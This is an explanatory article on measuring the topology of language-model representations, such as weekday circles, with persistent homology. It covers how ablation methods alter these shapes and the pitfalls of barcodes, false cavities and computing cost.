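# The topology of model representations and how it changes after targeted ablation

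## What is the shape of a model's representations, and why remove parts of the model to study it?

A neural network converts each input into a series of long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Over many inputs, these lists form a cloud of points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The cloud may fall into separate clumps, close into a ring or surround an empty region. Topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with shape in this coarse sense, provides ways to detect and count such features. Ablation is a method from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks compute, in which an experimenter removes or neutralises one part of a network and observes what changes. The two can be combined by measuring the cloud's shape before and after an ablation. Many researchers have done one or the other, but few have done both on the same language model, so most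 conclusions about how ablation changes a language model's topology combine results from separate experiments.

### Hidden states and point clouds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, a stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe every one of these parts as adding its output to a running vector, the residual stream. For one token, the state after layer l is

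h_l = h_(l−1) + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its feed-forward network

so the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The vector h_l is the token's hidden state at layer l. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, worked with a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

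The individual numbers in a hidden state need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. A rotation also preserves the distances between hidden states, which is a good reason to study the states' positions relative to one another rather than their individual coordinates.

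The days of the week are a convenient example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, wrote 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and filled each with all seven days. They recorded the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the weekday's token after one chosen layer, which gave 140 points, one per sentence. Averaging over the templates left one point per day, and these seven points lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had reported the same arrangement in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

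A model has many such clouds, one for each layer and token position, and their shapes differ. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" They recovered a circle across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B at the token that names the starting day. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The choice of inputs matters as much. When Gupta and colleagues took weekdays from web text instead of templates, the points for a single day scattered over 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They then put each of the seven days into every passage and subtracted the average of the seven, which removes whatever the passage contributes to every day alike. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven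 tight clusters appeared. "The shape of a model's representations" therefore means the shape of one cloud, from one set of inputs, at one layer and token position, after any averaging by the experimenter.

### The manifold hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues drew their circle by fitting a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. No data point lies between Monday and Tuesday, so that stretch of the curve comes from the fitting procedure, and the circle is already an interpretation of the data. Calling it a representation manifold is a stronger claim. It means that the hidden states for a concept lie on or near a smooth shape with few dimensions, and that a position on the shape corresponds to a value of the concept. The shape need not be a curve. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) presents a sphere on which points correspond to the positions of stars and constellations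 in the night sky.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make the claim precise in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, and assume a continuous one-to-one map from these values to directions in the space of hidden states. Under this assumption, if the set of values is closed and bounded, the representations have the same topology as the values. Values that fill an interval give a curve with two ends, values that run round a cycle give a loop, and m separate values give m separate points.

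The hidden states for weekdays should fill a ring if the model represents time as running continuously through the week, but form only seven points arranged in a circle if it represents seven names. Engels and colleagues found support for continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far. They also pushed the hidden state halfway round the ring towards the next or previous day and asked the model to predict an hour. This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

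That is fairly strong evidence for seven states and against a ring, at least in this model. As Gupta and colleagues say, it doesn't rule out manifolds in general, because weekdays are discrete and a concept such as colour may turn out differently. The manifold is one of several hypotheses about the shape of the data. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for comparing candidate shapes on the same hidden states.

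### Topology and geometry

Geometry describes a shape's distances, angles and curvature, while topology describes only the properties that survive bending and stretching without tearing or gluing. A circle, an ellipse and a crumpled rubber band therefore have the same topology despite their different geometry. This makes topology useful for studying representations, which are rarely tidy. For example, the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B look like flat circles in the usual two-dimensional plots. Modell and colleagues found that they also weave up and down through a third dimension, which leaves their topology unchanged.

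The bending may well be useful to the model. If a quantity z runs along a nearly straight line of hidden states, a later layer can obtain little more than z itself by a linear operation. If the line curves through additional dimensions, linear operations can also yield z², z³ and so on, which Modell and colleagues suggest as a reason for networks to curve their representations. Topological measurements don't detect this curvature, so an ablation could straighten the curve and severely damage the computation without changing the topology.

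Betti numbers summarise the topology. β0 counts connected pieces, β1 counts independent loops and β2 counts enclosed cavities.

| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven separate points | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Any loop drawn on a disc can shrink to a point without leaving the disc, so the disc has no holes. A circle has one hole, because a loop that goes all the way around it can't shrink to a point. A torus has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and its surface encloses one hollow space. If a model continuously represented two cyclic concepts that vary independently, such as the day of the week and the hour of the day, together they would form a torus.

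On its own, a finite set of n distinct points has n connected components (β0 = n) and no holes in any dimension. To find a ring in it, we have to join nearby points, and the result depends on how close two points must be before we join them. Persistent homology varies this distance across all scales and records in a barcode the scales at which each hole appears and disappears.

### Why a measured shape is not enough

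Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic to get 14, and only in later layers converting 14 into February. The model has circles for weekdays and months, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round the month circle, as one might expect. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model produced the ordinary sum over 60 per cent of the time (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month.

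So a model can contain a shape without using it for the computation that seems to call for it. The weekday circle still affects the answer, though. Engels and colleagues changed only the position on this circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and set everything else in the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the entire layer. They intervened at the token that names the day, while the base-10 addition takes place at the last token of the question. The two results are consistent if the circle carries the information about which day the question names and the addition then proceeds without it. Establishing that the circle affects the answer required interventions on the running model, of which ablation is the simplest, because a plot of hidden states could not have shown it.

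### The kinds of ablation

Let a(x) be the value of a component on input x. The component may be a single unit of a feed-forward network, a direction, an attention head or a whole layer. Ablating it means running the model on x with a(x) replaced by another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out the common choices for this value and adds the last one in the table.

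| Ablation | Value put in place of a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of a over a reference set of inputs |
| Resampling | a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Optimal | the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones |

All four remove whatever a(x) carried about the particular input, but they differ in what they leave behind. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A head that always adds roughly the same vector may serve later layers as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models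 for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing even an irrelevant component can in this way disturb relevant ones in later layers, because all of them share one residual stream. However, the practical forms of mean ablation tried in *Thinking Sparks!* were often too weak to distinguish one group of heads from another, and its main experiments use zero ablation.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation does harm. Deletion removes information that later computation needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the rest of the network responds as if to a different input, or to a combination that never arose in training. They measured both effects in GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7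 per cent of that of resampling and 33.0 per cent of that of mean ablation. Optimal ablation deletes just as much information, so the rest of the damage from the other three methods comes from spoofing. This matters for measuring topology because spoofing can produce abnormal hidden states, which add points where the intact model has none, and the measurement will count those points as structure.

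Attention heads are convenient targets because each adds a separate term to the residual stream. Testing them one by one takes L × H runs in a model with L layers of H heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the practice to a 2019 study that tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. For weekdays, the obvious candidates are successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Zero-ablating a whole layer makes it add nothing, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. Researchers can also silence individual units. Feucht and colleagues traced the base-10 addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feed-forward network.

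Directional ablation acts on the hidden state itself. Given a direction v of unit length, it subtracts the component of h along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Afterwards h′·v = 0 for every input, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to directions associated with single languages and then let the model continue from h′. Its predictions deteriorated much more on text in the target language than on text in others. The mean-centred form, which Srivastav used, sets the component along v to its average instead of to zero. With μ for the mean hidden state,

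h′ = h − ((h − μ)·v)v

The results of the two formulas differ by the same vector, (μ·v)v, for every input. The two clouds therefore have the same shape where the ablation is applied, because one is a shifted copy of the other. Later layers receive different values, however, and may respond differently.

A circle occupies a plane, so removing it takes two directions. For a subspace of k dimensions, one collects k perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix V and computes

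h′ = h − VVᵀh

or, mean-centred, h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − μ). Resampling has a counterpart here too: Feucht and colleagues replace the part of h inside the subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt, h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_other − h). The intervention by Engels and colleagues on the weekday circle turns the procedure inside out, since it averages away everything except the chosen plane.

Many of the directions that researchers remove come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes coefficients f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then a reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, in the notation of Deng and colleagues. There are many more coefficients than numbers in x, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one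 input. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary direction, or feature, which often matches a recognisable theme in the text. One can ablate a feature by setting its coefficient to zero or by directional ablation along its column. Directional ablation is more drastic because it also removes what overlapping features contribute along that direction. Curved shapes fit this scheme awkwardly. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows features that each cover one region of a manifold. For example, one temperature feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Ablating a single feature may therefore damage part of a manifold and leave the rest intact. Engels and colleagues had to group similar features and reconstruct the hidden states from the whole group to find the weekday circle in GPT-2.

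### What the comparison asks

Suppose the weekday points form a loop and an experimenter ablates a head. The loop may disappear, survive, or be replaced by loops and gaps that the intact model never had. Each outcome has more than one possible explanation. If the loop disappears, the head may have been building it, or the ablation may have wrecked the hidden states altogether. If it survives, the head may have had nothing to do with it, or other components may supply the same information. New structure may be something the head had been suppressing, or an effect of spoofing. The experimenter therefore has to interpret the shape together with the model's performance. If the model still answers weekday questions correctly without the loop, its answers did not depend on the loop. But if it can no longer write a sentence, the experimenter can learn little about weekdays from the loop's disappearance.

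The effect of removing a direction also depends on where it is measured. At the ablated site, one can compute the new point cloud from stored hidden states using the ablation formula, without running the network again. In later layers, the effect depends on what the network does next. Later heads can bring in the same information from other tokens, and later layers can write into the removed direction again or magnify or damp the change. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state around the weekday ring in equal steps at layer 2, the response in later layers was small near each day and large between days, and this contrast grew from layer to layer.

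Srivastav found that the effect of removing a direction can depend heavily on the layer where it is removed. Given Chinese prompts, Qwen 3.5-2B, a 24-layer model, wrote 89.0 per cent of its output in Chinese characters. Removing the direction that separates Chinese from English did not change that figure when done at an early or middle layer, even though the direction was gone from that layer's hidden states. Removing it at layer 24 reduced the figure to 17.6 per cent.

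## How does persistent homology measure the shape of a set of hidden states?

Persistent homology needs only the distances between the points in a cloud. The calculation is mechanical, but an experimenter has to make several decisions before it begins. Any of them can make a loop appear or vanish even when the model hasn't changed.

### Choosing the points

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose such as giving harmless answers. At each saved stage of training, they ran the model on the same 750 prompts and recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token at five evenly spaced layers. This gave a cloud of 750 points for each layer at each stage.

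The last token suits this kind of study because attention heads can bring it information from the entire prompt. When Malhotra and colleagues rebuilt the clouds from the last 16 tokens of each prompt, they found the differences between their training objectives mainly near the final token.

The inputs also have to contain the concept in question, because homology can't find a circle of weekdays in a cloud of hidden states that includes hardly any weekdays. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes an attempt to automatically recover the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The method groups the features of a ready-made sparse autoencoder, collects the tokens that activate each group from a sample of one million, and looks for loops in the reconstructed hidden states. No group produced the circle. One of the groups with the highest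 loop scores consisted largely of fragments from the beginnings of texts, such as "E" and "PRE". The author suspects that the cause was the token sample or the autoencoder, since Engels and colleagues had trained their own autoencoder.

### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, is the usual choice. Rotating or shifting the entire cloud doesn't change it. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden-state vectors, so it ignores their lengths. If all the vectors have length 1, a Euclidean distance of c corresponds to a cosine distance of c²/2, so both distances connect the pairs in the same order and produce the same holes at different scales.

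Euclidean and cosine distance can give different topologies when the hidden states vary in length. Suppose the states form a ring in a plane through the origin, and the origin lies outside the ring. Seen from the origin, the ring covers only an arc of directions, so its loop disappears under cosine distance. Cosine distance also depends on where the origin lies. The zero and mean-centred forms of directional ablation give results that differ only by a shift, so their Euclidean barcodes at the ablated site are identical, but their cosine barcodes may differ.

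A third option is to measure distance along the data. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, consider this the most appropriate choice for points sampled from a manifold. To estimate it, one connects each point to its nearest neighbours and adds up the steps on the shortest path between two points. This helps when a curve folds back close to itself, because the path follows the curve instead of jumping across. However, a single wrong connection can create a shortcut across the middle of a ring. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, drew 1,000 points from a noisy circle and connected each to its 15 nearest neighbours. Adding ten random connections severely changed the shortest paths.

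They recommend distances that account for all routes between two points. One is effective resistance. In its simplest form, it is the average number of steps a random walker needs to go from one point to the other and back, divided by the sum of all points' neighbour counts. In large graphs, this value depends almost entirely on how many neighbours the two points have, so they use a version that corrects for this. The ten random connections hardly affected the corrected version. Diffusion distance, which is similar, compares where two walkers, one starting from each point, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

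They abandoned Euclidean distance mainly because noise in many dimensions distorts it. They placed a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. On average, this adds 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the squared distance between any two points. Two points from the same place on the circle then lie about 2.5 apart instead of 0, and two from opposite ends about √(4 + 6.25) = 3.2 apart instead of 2. With distances this similar, the bar of the true loop can't be distinguished from those of accidental loops. With effective resistance, the true loop stood out again. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so the problem could be worse there. But the unwanted variation in a model need not spread evenly over all of them, so this experiment doesn't show how bad the problem is in practice.

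### Reducing and rescaling the cloud

Removing dimensions before measuring distances also removes the noise in those dimensions. Keeping only the two dimensions that contain the circle above would reduce the amount that noise adds to the squared distances from 6.25 to 0.25. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* projects each cloud onto its first 20 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most.

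It is hard to know which directions to keep when projecting the data. Damrich and colleagues object to one such remedy because it requires the true dimension of the data, which is rarely known. Projection can also discard a small ring if the ring lies in directions where the cloud varies least. It can even create a loop. For example, a shallow helix is an open curve, but it looks like a circle when viewed from above.

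Rescaling the hidden states can also change the results. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses H0 to choose the layer at which to steer a model, that is, to add a vector to its hidden states to change its behavior. The method first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few large coordinates don't dominate the distances. The paper also tests scaling every point to length 1 afterwards. With Qwen2.5-3B and a single steered layer, this second step changed which layers were chosen and raised the average probability of the desired answer from 64.9 to 71.8 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B it made practically no difference.

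An experimenter can compute the barcode for random subsamples if the cloud has too many points to process, or to test how much the result depends on particular prompts. A subsample has wider gaps between points than the full cloud, so its loops tend to appear at larger scales, and only subsamples of equal size are comparable. Malhotra and colleagues used 64 subsamples of each cloud. They averaged the results before doing any statistics because the subsamples overlap and can't count as 64 independent measurements.

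### Joining the points

A simplex is a triangle generalised to any number of dimensions. A point is a 0-simplex, an edge a 1-simplex, a filled triangle a 2-simplex and a solid tetrahedron a 3-simplex. A k-simplex has k + 1 corners. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains all of their faces, so a complex that contains a triangle must also contain its three edges and three corners.

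The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t contains every group of points whose distances from one another are all at most t. Two points that close give an edge, three give a filled triangle, four a tetrahedron, and so on. The original coordinates no longer play any role, because the table of distances determines the complex. As t grows, simplices enter the complex and never leave it, which gives the nested sequence called a filtration:

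K₀ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ … ⊆ K_m

*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019), the paper on the most widely used program for the task, uses this convention. Naitzat and colleagues instead join points at distance 2ε and call ε the scale, which halves every number in the barcode.

### Cycles and boundaries

Counting the holes in a complex is a problem in linear algebra. The simplest version uses arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A sum of edges is then just a set of edges, and an edge that occurs twice cancels. The boundary operator ∂_k sends a k-simplex to the sum of its faces of one dimension lower. For an edge and a triangle,

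∂₁[a, b] = a + b

∂₂[a, b, c] = [a, b] + [b, c] + [a, c]

In a closed loop of edges, every corner belongs to two edges, so all the corners cancel and the boundary of the loop is zero. A cycle is any sum of k-simplices with zero boundary. The edge of a filled triangle is a cycle, but it doesn't go around a hole, because the triangle fills it. Holes are therefore the cycles that remain after we disregard those that bound something:

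H_k = ker ∂_k / im ∂_(k+1)

The kernel, ker ∂_k, contains all k-dimensional cycles, and the image, im ∂_(k+1), contains those that are boundaries of simplices one dimension higher. Dividing by the boundaries means that two cycles count as the same hole if they differ only by a boundary. A loop around a ring and the same loop with a detour round one filled triangle are the same element of H1. The Betti number is the dimension of this quotient:

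β_k = (number of k-simplices − rank ∂_k) − rank ∂_(k+1)

Bauer's program can also calculate modulo other prime numbers. The choice of prime doesn't change the Betti numbers of circles and spheres, but it can matter for other shapes. A Klein bottle has the same Betti numbers as a torus modulo 2 but not modulo 3.

To get the barcode, the algorithm adds the simplices one at a time in order of scale. Each new simplex either creates a hole of its own dimension or fills one of the dimension below. For example, a new edge either closes a loop or connects two separate pieces. The algorithm pairs each simplex that fills a hole with the simplex that created it. The hole's birth is the scale of the simplex that created it, and its death is the scale of the simplex that filled it. When two holes merge, only the younger one dies.

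### Seven points on a circle

Seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are an idealised version of the weekday averages. The distance between two points k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which gives 0.868 for neighbours, 1.564 for points two steps apart and 1.950 for three. The complex changes only at these three scales.

| Scale | Edges | Triangles | Rank ∂₁ | Rank ∂₂ | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
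| Below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 and above | 21 | 35 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.868 the seven edges close into a ring, and β1 = 7 − 6 − 0 = 1. At 1.564 each set of three consecutive points becomes a filled triangle. The seven triangles form a band around the ring and leave its hole open, so β1 = 14 − 6 − 7 = 1. At 1.950 every pair is joined and every triangle is filled, so the hole disappears. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) gives the general rule. For n equally spaced points, each joined to its k nearest neighbours on each side, the complex has the topology of a circle when k/n is between 0 and 1/3.

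The barcode has seven bars in H0. Six run from 0 to 0.868, when the points merge, and the seventh never ends because the complex stays in one piece. H1 has a single bar from 0.868 to 1.950. Higher dimensions have no bars.

If the 140 weekday points of Gupta and colleagues formed seven tight clusters on the circle, the H1 bar would be nearly the same as for seven points. A continuous ring would also give one long H1 bar, so that bar alone doesn't show whether the model has seven states or a ring. The H0 bars distinguish the two cases. Seven clusters give 133 short H0 bars, which end as the points within each cluster merge, and six long ones, which end as neighbouring clusters merge. A ring of 140 evenly spread points gives 139 short H0 bars, and its loop appears much earlier than the loop formed by the clusters.

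### Six points and a false cavity

Six equally spaced points on a unit circle produce a cavity as well as a loop. The distances between them are 1, √3 ≈ 1.732 and 2, and the loop appears at 1. At √3, each point joins every other point except the one directly opposite, which gives a complex with 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 triangles. It has no tetrahedra, because any four of the six points include an opposite pair. This complex is the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a cavity. The loop dies because it can now shrink to a point across the surface, and H2 gains a bar from √3 to 2, where the opposite points join and the cavity fills.

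The cavity is an artefact of the construction, since the six points lie on a flat circle, which has no cavity. The construction fills every fully joined group of points, whether or not the resulting solid fits into the space where the points lie. Twelve points, one for each month, give three false cavities at scales between √3 and 1.932, and then a false five-dimensional hole until 2, according to a formula from Adamaszek and Adams. They also show that even a complete circle produces holes of dimension 3, 5, 7 and so on as the scale increases.

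Regular spacing isn't the cause. Park (2026), in *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples*, calculated how often each topology occurs for n random points on a circle. The trouble starts when the scale passes one third of the circumference, measured along the arc. For large n, at a scale of 1/3 + a·n^(−3/2), the probabilities depend only on λ = 3a²/2:

| Topology of the complex | Probability |
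|---|---|
| Circle | e^(−λ) |
| No holes | λe^(−λ) |
| m false cavities | e^(−λ) λ^(m+1) / (m+1)! |

At λ = 2 the complex is still a circle in 14 per cent of samples, has no holes in 27 per cent and has at least one false cavity in the remaining 59 per cent. The range of scales in which this happens shrinks quickly as n increases, so false cavities should be short-lived in large random samples of a perfect circle. They are more of a problem in small regular clouds, such as averages for weekdays or months, and in loops that aren't perfect circles. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) proves that, over some ranges of scales, every sufficiently dense sample of a regular polygon gives false spheres of even dimension. A polygon is the same as a circle when distance is measured along its outline, so this result also depends on the choice of distance.

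The false cavity in this example appears at exactly the scale at which the loop dies, so an H2 bar that begins where a long H1 bar ends may not reflect a real cavity.

### Summarising a barcode

A cloud of 750 points has 750 bars in H0 alone, so most studies reduce the barcode to a few numbers. In the following definitions, a bar has birth b, death d and lifetime d − b, and the bar that never ends is left out.

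| Summary | Definition | Seven points | Six points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lifetime, H1 | largest d − b | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Death-to-birth ratio, H1 | d / b | 2.25 | 1.73 |
| Total persistence, H0 | sum of all d − b | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Persistence entropy, H0 | −Σ p ln p, where p is a bar's share of the total persistence | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| Betti curve | number of bars with b ≤ t < d, as a function of t | β1 = 1 from 0.868 to 1.950 | β1 = 1 from 1 to 1.732 |

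The longest lifetime is the most intuitive measure, but it depends on the size of the cloud. Doubling all distances doubles it, so it is unsuitable for comparing layers whose hidden states differ in length. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* therefore scales lifetimes by the diameter of the cloud and also tries the death-to-birth ratio, which doubling doesn't affect. The ratio still depends on the type of distance. If the circle's centre is at the origin, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance squares the ratio, from 2.25 to 5.05 for the seven points. The ratio also can't be used for H0, because every birth there is 0.

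Total persistence in H0 is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points, because the tree's edge lengths are the scales at which pieces merge. Nguyen and colleagues use this length as their score for a layer. It doesn't change when the whole cloud shifts, and it grows in proportion when the cloud is scaled up. A large value may mean that points are spread out everywhere, or that one long edge connects two tight clusters, so Nguyen and colleagues also report the longest edge's share of the total. For the seven points, this share is one sixth.

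Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total persistence is divided among the bars. It is 0 for a single bar and ln n for n bars of equal length. Since it uses only proportions, it can't distinguish a cloud from an enlarged copy. A Betti curve preserves more information by recording how many holes exist at each scale, and the area under it equals the total persistence. It doesn't show whether a hole at one scale is the same as a hole at another, so one bar from 1 to 3 has the same curve as two bars, one from 1 to 2 and the other from 2 to 3.

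Malhotra and colleagues computed 41 such numbers for each cloud, including counts, entropies, and the averages and spreads of births, deaths and lifetimes. They compared the results with random clouds of the same size and dimension and found that single numbers such as H0 entropy carried little of the signal, which was in how all 41 changed together. Studies of ablation often need to compare entire barcodes instead, using a distance between them.

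### When a long bar misleads

Long bars deserve more trust because true loops last longer than accidental ones. In a densely sampled ring, the true loop appears at a scale of about the spacing between neighbouring points and dies at a scale set by the ring's size. A loop formed by the chance positions of a few neighbouring points is hardly wider than that spacing, so it dies soon after it appears. Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem that supports this reasoning by showing that if a manifold is sampled densely enough relative to how sharply it bends, the union of balls of a suitable radius around the points has the same homology as the manifold. Moving the points slightly also changes the births and deaths only slightly.

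Uneven sampling and noise can both shorten the bar of a true loop. A ring closes only when the distance threshold reaches its widest gap, so uneven sampling makes the bar start later. In the worked example of *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, 20 points sampled at random from a circle of radius 1 give a loop that lasts from 0.85 to 1.79. Twenty equally spaced points would have closed the ring at 0.31, and even seven would have closed it only slightly later than the random sample did. The effect of noise depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, Damrich and colleagues found that stray points in the middle of the circle made the hole fill up early. In 20 dimensions the loop appeared late because noise had pushed neighbours apart, and in 50 dimensions it was lost.

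Some true loops are short-lived even without noise. A loop ten units long but only one unit wide dies at a scale of roughly one, because the construction fills it from side to side. A cloud can also contain a small ring and a large one, and the small one may die before the large one appears. In that case no single scale shows the correct Betti numbers, and keeping only the longest bar would miss the small ring. Dividing each hole's death scale by its birth scale is fairer here, since it measures the hole relative to the spacing at which it formed.

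The opposite error is a long bar without a closed loop. Suppose the points follow a circle of radius 1 but leave a gap of 30 degrees, like the letter C. Once the scale reaches the width of the gap, 0.52, the two ends join, and the barcode shows a loop that lasts until about 1.73. Twelve equally spaced points on a full circle give nearly the same H1 bar. The long bar therefore doesn't show whether the curve is closed, which matters for a concept that might be either cyclic or merely ordered. Measuring distance along the data can distinguish the two cases, provided that the connections between neighbours don't bridge the gap.

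A bar's length is also relative. The false cavity of the six points lasts only 0.27, compared with 0.73 for the loop, but it is the only bar in H2, so there are no shorter H2 bars to compare it with. Deciding whether a bar is long enough to count as real structure requires a null model.

### Computing cost

Finding loops requires triangles, because they determine which loops are filled in. A set of n points has up to n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, or about 166 million for 1,000 points. Finding cavities requires tetrahedra, and the same 1,000 points have up to about 41 billion of them. Naitzat and colleagues report that the computation needed to find Betti numbers grows roughly as the number of simplices to the power 2.38. In 2020 they considered full persistent homology largely infeasible for standard image datasets. They computed barcodes only once, on the input data, and then used a fixed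 scale for all layers of their networks.

H0 takes little computation by comparison. It needs only the minimum spanning tree, which one can build by going through the pairs of hidden states from closest to farthest and keeping each edge that connects two separate pieces.

In practice, computing H1 takes much less work than the number of triangles suggests. Bauer's program, Ripser, recalculates parts of the huge matrix of simplices when needed instead of storing it, which is faster than reading them back from memory. It also works with the transposed problem, cohomology, which yields the same barcode. As *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) explains, the matrix for H1 then has one column per edge instead of one per triangle, or about 500,000 columns instead of 166 million for 1,000 points. Every triangle enters the complex at the same scale as its longest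 edge, so most loops that a new edge creates are filled immediately, and Ripser can skip a large share of these edge-triangle pairs. It also stops at the scale where some point is joined to all others, since no holes can exist from then on.

Bauer tested the program on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory:

| Points | Highest dimension | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | H1 | 2.4 s | 97 MB |
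| 192 | H2 | 0.66 s | 116 MB |
| 512 | H2 | 5.5 s | 518 MB |
| 50| H7 | 3.7 s | 201 MB |

The best competing program took 95 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory for the 2,000 points. One can process far larger clouds by ignoring distances above a threshold, but the death of any hole that survives to the threshold is then unknown.

At these speeds, H2 is feasible for a few hundred points, so computing time alone doesn't explain why most studies of language models stop at H1. Repeating the computation adds to the time. With five layers and 64 subsamples, Malhotra and colleagues needed 320 barcodes for each stage of training, and an experimenter who ablates many components one by one needs a similar number for every ablation. Detecting a cavity also takes many more points than detecting a loop. About 21 points cover a circle of radius 1 at a spacing of 0.3, but a sphere of the same radius takes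 about 160, and if the sample leaves large gaps in the surface, the cavity may not appear in the barcode.

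## Does the method recover the right shape when the answer is known?

Researchers can test persistent homology on networks whose representations have a known shape, either because an experimenter built the data to have it or because the task mathematically requires it. But a network may change the shape between input and output, so we can't infer the shape of the hidden layers' representations from the input's shape alone.

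### Discs, linked rings and nested spheres

In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues built three data sets, each with two classes of points so tangled that no simple boundary could separate them. The table describes one class from each set.

| Class | Arrangement | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine discs | lying in the holes of a larger disc | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine solid rings | each linked with a ring of the other class | 9 | 9 | 0 |
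| Nine spheres | each between a larger sphere and a ball of the other class | 9 | 0 | 9 |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, until every network classified all its training points correctly. They then computed the Betti numbers at each layer from samples of 2,600 to 11,250 points.

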